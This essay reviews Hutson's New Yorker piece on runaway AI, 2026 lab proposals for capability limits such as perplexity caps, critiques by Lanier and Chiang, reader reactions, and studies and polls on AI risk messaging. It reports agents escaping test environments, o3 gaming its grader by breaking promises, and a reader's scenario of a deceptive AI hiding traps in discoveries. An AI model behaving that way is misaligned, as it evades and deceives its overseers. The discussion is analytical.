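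Anthropic called the section on state laws in its draft bill "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law, partly because its ideas about slowing AI development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for.

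### Limits proposed by the companies

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading labs were talking about slowing down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Researchers had resigned, and there had been recent disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their test environments. But demand for OpenAI's latest model gave the company a strong commercial reason to keep going. It had just stopped accepting new customers for its 200-dollar ChatGPT plan because that demand was using up its computing power.

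On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on the limits, and each would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. But the proposal also describes two of the incentives on Hutson's list. It praises commercial competition for driving progress and notes that countries see the most capable systems as vital to their security.

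Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

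The two-lab example implies that no lab will pause alone, but here one did. One explanation is that the example allows only a full pause or none, while a real lab can slow down a little without losing much, and the lab itself benefits from better security. Six weeks is also much shorter than the six months the pause letter requested.

A limit on AI has to apply to something people can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability p to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 lowers its perplexity to 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit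 on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Researchers can use the measure to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who prefers the measure to a cap on computing power because it also reflects gains in efficiency. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

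In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures and offered to work together, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which any complete scheme would need to offset. Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful assistants by being rewarded for good results, so it misses much of what makes models capable. A lab that had reached its limit could keep improving its models by doing more reinforcement learning.

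Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow AI progress, using open-weight models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, or between 16 and 34 months across the interval. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve and warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. The slowdown would be smaller if labs responded by moving money into reinforcement learning.

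A limit on perplexity alone could also make the remaining progress riskier, because it would give labs a reason to do more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made o3 more sensitive to its grader. Any agreement would therefore need to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Labs would also have to trust each other's figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its own risk teams have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. This would make cheating easier to detect at one company, but Anthropic's rivals have no obligation to admit inspectors, and none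 of the companies' proposals yet includes a penalty for a lab that exceeds the limit.

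## How the essay and others like it reached general readers

Hutson's essay centers on the singularity and whether anyone can prevent it. He introduces alignment as a growing field of research that tries to reduce the danger, and explains it largely through failures. He writes that even fairly simple AI systems can "break bad in bizarre ways". Someone in the essay compares building AI to creating an alien race that will take over. When Schechtman raised this comparison on WhoWhatWhy, Hutson accepted it and said, "We're inviting it here." Human extinction also comes up, as a possible next stage of evolution.

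The question in the essay's title is gripping, but it implies that runaway A.I. is already on its way. In the MetaFilter thread *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?*, a reader called eustatic complained that the essay treats the singularity as inevitable. Eustatic wrote that oil companies also present themselves as inevitable, and that people then stop imagining political solutions.

Hutson had noticed a similar fatalism among researchers. In a passage that another reader copied into the thread, he writes that some of them seem to expect disaster, yet calls to stop the work are rare enough to make news. The AI researcher Jeff Clune told him that ever more powerful AI would arrive "regardless of what I do", and that he aimed to help its development go as well as possible.

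### Two other New Yorker essays

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft and a pioneer of virtual reality, thinks the alien comparison is a mistake. He published his own *New Yorker* essay, *There Is No A.I.*, on 20 April 2023, less than four weeks before Hutson's. He argued that there are ways to control the technology, but that people first have to stop mythologizing it.

Lanier told UnHerd that a large AI model is "a giant mash-up of human expression". In his view, a chatbot that starts behaving strangely may be imitating a soap opera or fan fiction, and engineers should explain its behavior by tracing it to the people who wrote the originals. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) describes a possible way to do this, a calculation that would estimate how much each human contribution influenced a given result. Lanier would also like the most important contributors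 to get paid.

Lanier takes extinction seriously, and told UnHerd that "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". He objects to talk of aliens on practical grounds, because nobody knows how to regulate an alien or what would count as harm from one. He refused to sign the pause letter for this reason. He compares AI to the flight software in the Boeing 737 Max, which led to two fatal crashes. He blames the crashes on how the company sold the software, withheld information and trained pilots, rather than on the software's basic function.

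Lanier's approach of tracing sources could explain a chatbot that talks like a soap-opera villain, but it would explain much less about OpenAI's o3. As its training went on, o3 became more likely to break a promise if doing so would satisfy its grader. Rewards strengthened that habit, so there may be no human author to trace it to.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang warned in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* that bad metaphors can mislead people, and gave the popular comparison of AI to a genie as an example. He also mentioned Stuart Russell's use of King Midas, who appears in Hutson's essay too. Chiang preferred to compare AI to a management consultancy such as McKinsey, which works with 90 percent of the hundred largest American companies. Slashdot's *Will AI Become the New McKinsey?* quotes one of his examples, in which the drug company Purdue Pharma used McKinsey to find ways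 to "turbocharge" sales of the opioid OxyContin.

Chiang then imagines an AI that is completely obedient and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions. In the passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) reproduced in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, Chiang argues that this AI could still do as much harm as McKinsey. Building an AI that offers only socially beneficial solutions wouldn't help, because most companies would choose a rival that put shareholders first. The doomsday scenario in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* is therefore "A.I.-supercharged corporations" that destroy the environment and the working class, rather than an AI that makes paper clips.

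If Chiang is right, most of the harm he fears would remain even if engineers solved alignment in Hinton's sense and no AI ever tried to take over. Hutson comes close to this point when he asks "Whose values?" Both essays also describe companies trapped by competition, which keeps them from pausing in Hutson's account and from choosing the better-behaved AI in Chiang's.

Similar disagreements appear in wider public discussion. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found one debate over whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and another over whether to slow down or speed up its development. The two debates are separate, since Lanier rejects the idea of a machine mind but still worries about extinction.

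### What readers said

The MetaFilter thread began on 17 May, the day after the essay came out. Its commenters chose to take part, so we can't treat them as representative of *New Yorker* readers. Some hadn't read the essay, and one gave up on it after searching for Yudkowsky's name and finding it. L.P. Hatecraft, the essay's most persistent defender, argued for about seven hours before paying 12 dollars to get past the paywall.

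Many commenters thought the real danger was corporate power. The most popular comment, with 110 favorites, was that we already have a paper-clip maximizer and call it the stock market. Others expected managers to believe the hype and replace workers with software that couldn't do their jobs. One described a Texas professor who had asked ChatGPT whether it wrote his students' essays, believed its answer that it had written them all, and withheld the students' grades.

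A commenter called mittens asked how an AI could amass wealth, since a law would first have to let it own property. Another, bashism, suggested a less direct route, in which a deceptive machine could make scientific discoveries that people adopt without understanding them, and hide traps inside. The property objection is strongest against a machine acting alone, but it is weaker if companies hand over control because doing so is profitable, as the critics of corporate power expect them to.

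Some readers suspected that frightening articles about AI were a form of marketing. They argued that making AI sound powerful helps to sell it. L.P. Hatecraft thought this would be a convoluted way to advertise a product that anyone could try online, and added that calling AI powerful is different from calling it good. The suspicion may be fair to some companies, but a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit.

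Several people with long careers in computing said that the language models of 2023 were overrated. One commenter thought they could never be creative, and another expected decades of research before AI could think problems through. A reader called atoxyl replied that most of those who were worried had later systems in mind. Atoxyl had the better argument. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that by 2025 AI systems were good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

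The essay's use of Yudkowsky caused the most anger. One commenter, flabdablet, compared it to an article on vaccines that quotes Andrew Wakefield, the doctor behind a fraudulent study linking a vaccine to autism. L.P. Hatecraft answered that Wakefield had falsified data and that other vaccine researchers contradict him, whereas several researchers in the essay share a milder form of Yudkowsky's worry. Critics also said that Hutson quoted him uncritically, but this seems wrong, because the passage about airstrikes describes such measures as "draconian" and "extreme", and Hutson included Robin Hanson's doubts. A commenter called majick had a stronger complaint, that the essay never mentions Timnit Gebru or the linguist Emily Bender, both prominent critics of language models.

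L.P. Hatecraft also cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. flabdablet pointed out that the researchers were told to assume that such AI would exist. A researcher who gave the median answer but saw only a 20 percent chance of anyone building it would put the overall risk at 1 percent. But in a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers were asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment without being told to assume that human-level AI would exist. The median answer was again 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to Kestin and Soares.

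People who already worried about AI had doubts about the essay's reach. One reader who had moved into AI safety wondered how it would have affected her when she was just a philosophy student in New York. She noticed that it named some key figures but cited none of the sources she would have looked up. She doubted it would have changed her research interests much, but added that it might have.

When the editors of the magazine *Asterisk* began commissioning an issue on AI in January 2023, they expected to struggle to convince anyone outside "a small community of professional worriers". By June, *Asterisk*'s *Why Worry?* described a "vibe shift". Its evidence included essays in *The New Yorker* and the *Financial Times* that called AI a catastrophic threat. The editors don't name Hutson, though his essay fits the description better than Lanier's or Chiang's. They also mention Hinton, Bengio,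 a *Time* cover story and the British prime minister, so Hutson's essay was at most one of many influences.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

The *Asterisk* editors also took up a common criticism, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* had made this criticism in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

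In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, all five were about extinction, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

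The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat an effect as real only if its p-value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
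| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have dropped. Only one rating dropped, by 0.42 points, and it rose slightly when the researchers repeated the test. The headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

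Hutson's essay could have a larger effect than the headlines did, or a different one, because a headline takes seconds to read and the essay has room for arguments, characters and a doubter. People could also rate one worry higher without rating another lower, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

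Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person made 15 of these comparisons, seeing each message about three times.

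Among the themes, jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but they didn't test these explanations. They work for campaign and policy organizations and want to know what will get people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

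A message that comes last in a contest may still have an effect. With three messages per theme, the wording of one can also matter a great deal, and a single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Results for slogans also can't show what several thousand words of explanation would do. Still, the result points to a possible weakness in Hutson's approach. His example of a robot that steps on the cat is vivid, but it doesn't involve a threat to most readers' jobs or children.

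Data on internet searches give this some support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low in 2023, even when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

A book talk at Harvard in March 2026 was closer to reading a long essay. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the talk, and 89 of about 180 people answered both times.

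People estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

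Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the newcomers' rise.

These results suggest that a sustained argument can change the minds of people who are new to it, and a general magazine has many such readers. But this audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate was ten times the researchers' median. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Soares, who helped run the study, was promoting his own book. The survey came straight after the event, so it didn't measure whether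 any change of mind lasted.

### Public opinion in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The figures come from a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which Labow (2026) presented in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

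About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can worry about both. It also suggests that loss of control is a weak slogan mainly when people have to weigh it against other worries.

There is no good reason to credit Hutson's essay with any of this. The pollsters didn't ask people where their views came from, and people had plenty of other sources by then. Ortutay and Sanders mention that AI company leaders were themselves calling for a slowdown and that data centers had become an issue in major political races. Concern was also widespread soon after the essay appeared. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters in a YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.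 The questions in the two polls differed, so comparing the results can't show whether concern has grown.

The 2026 poll is relevant to Hutson's coordination problem. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. But only about half of Americans, or slightly fewer, rated competing with China as highly important, while far more said the same about keeping AI under human control.
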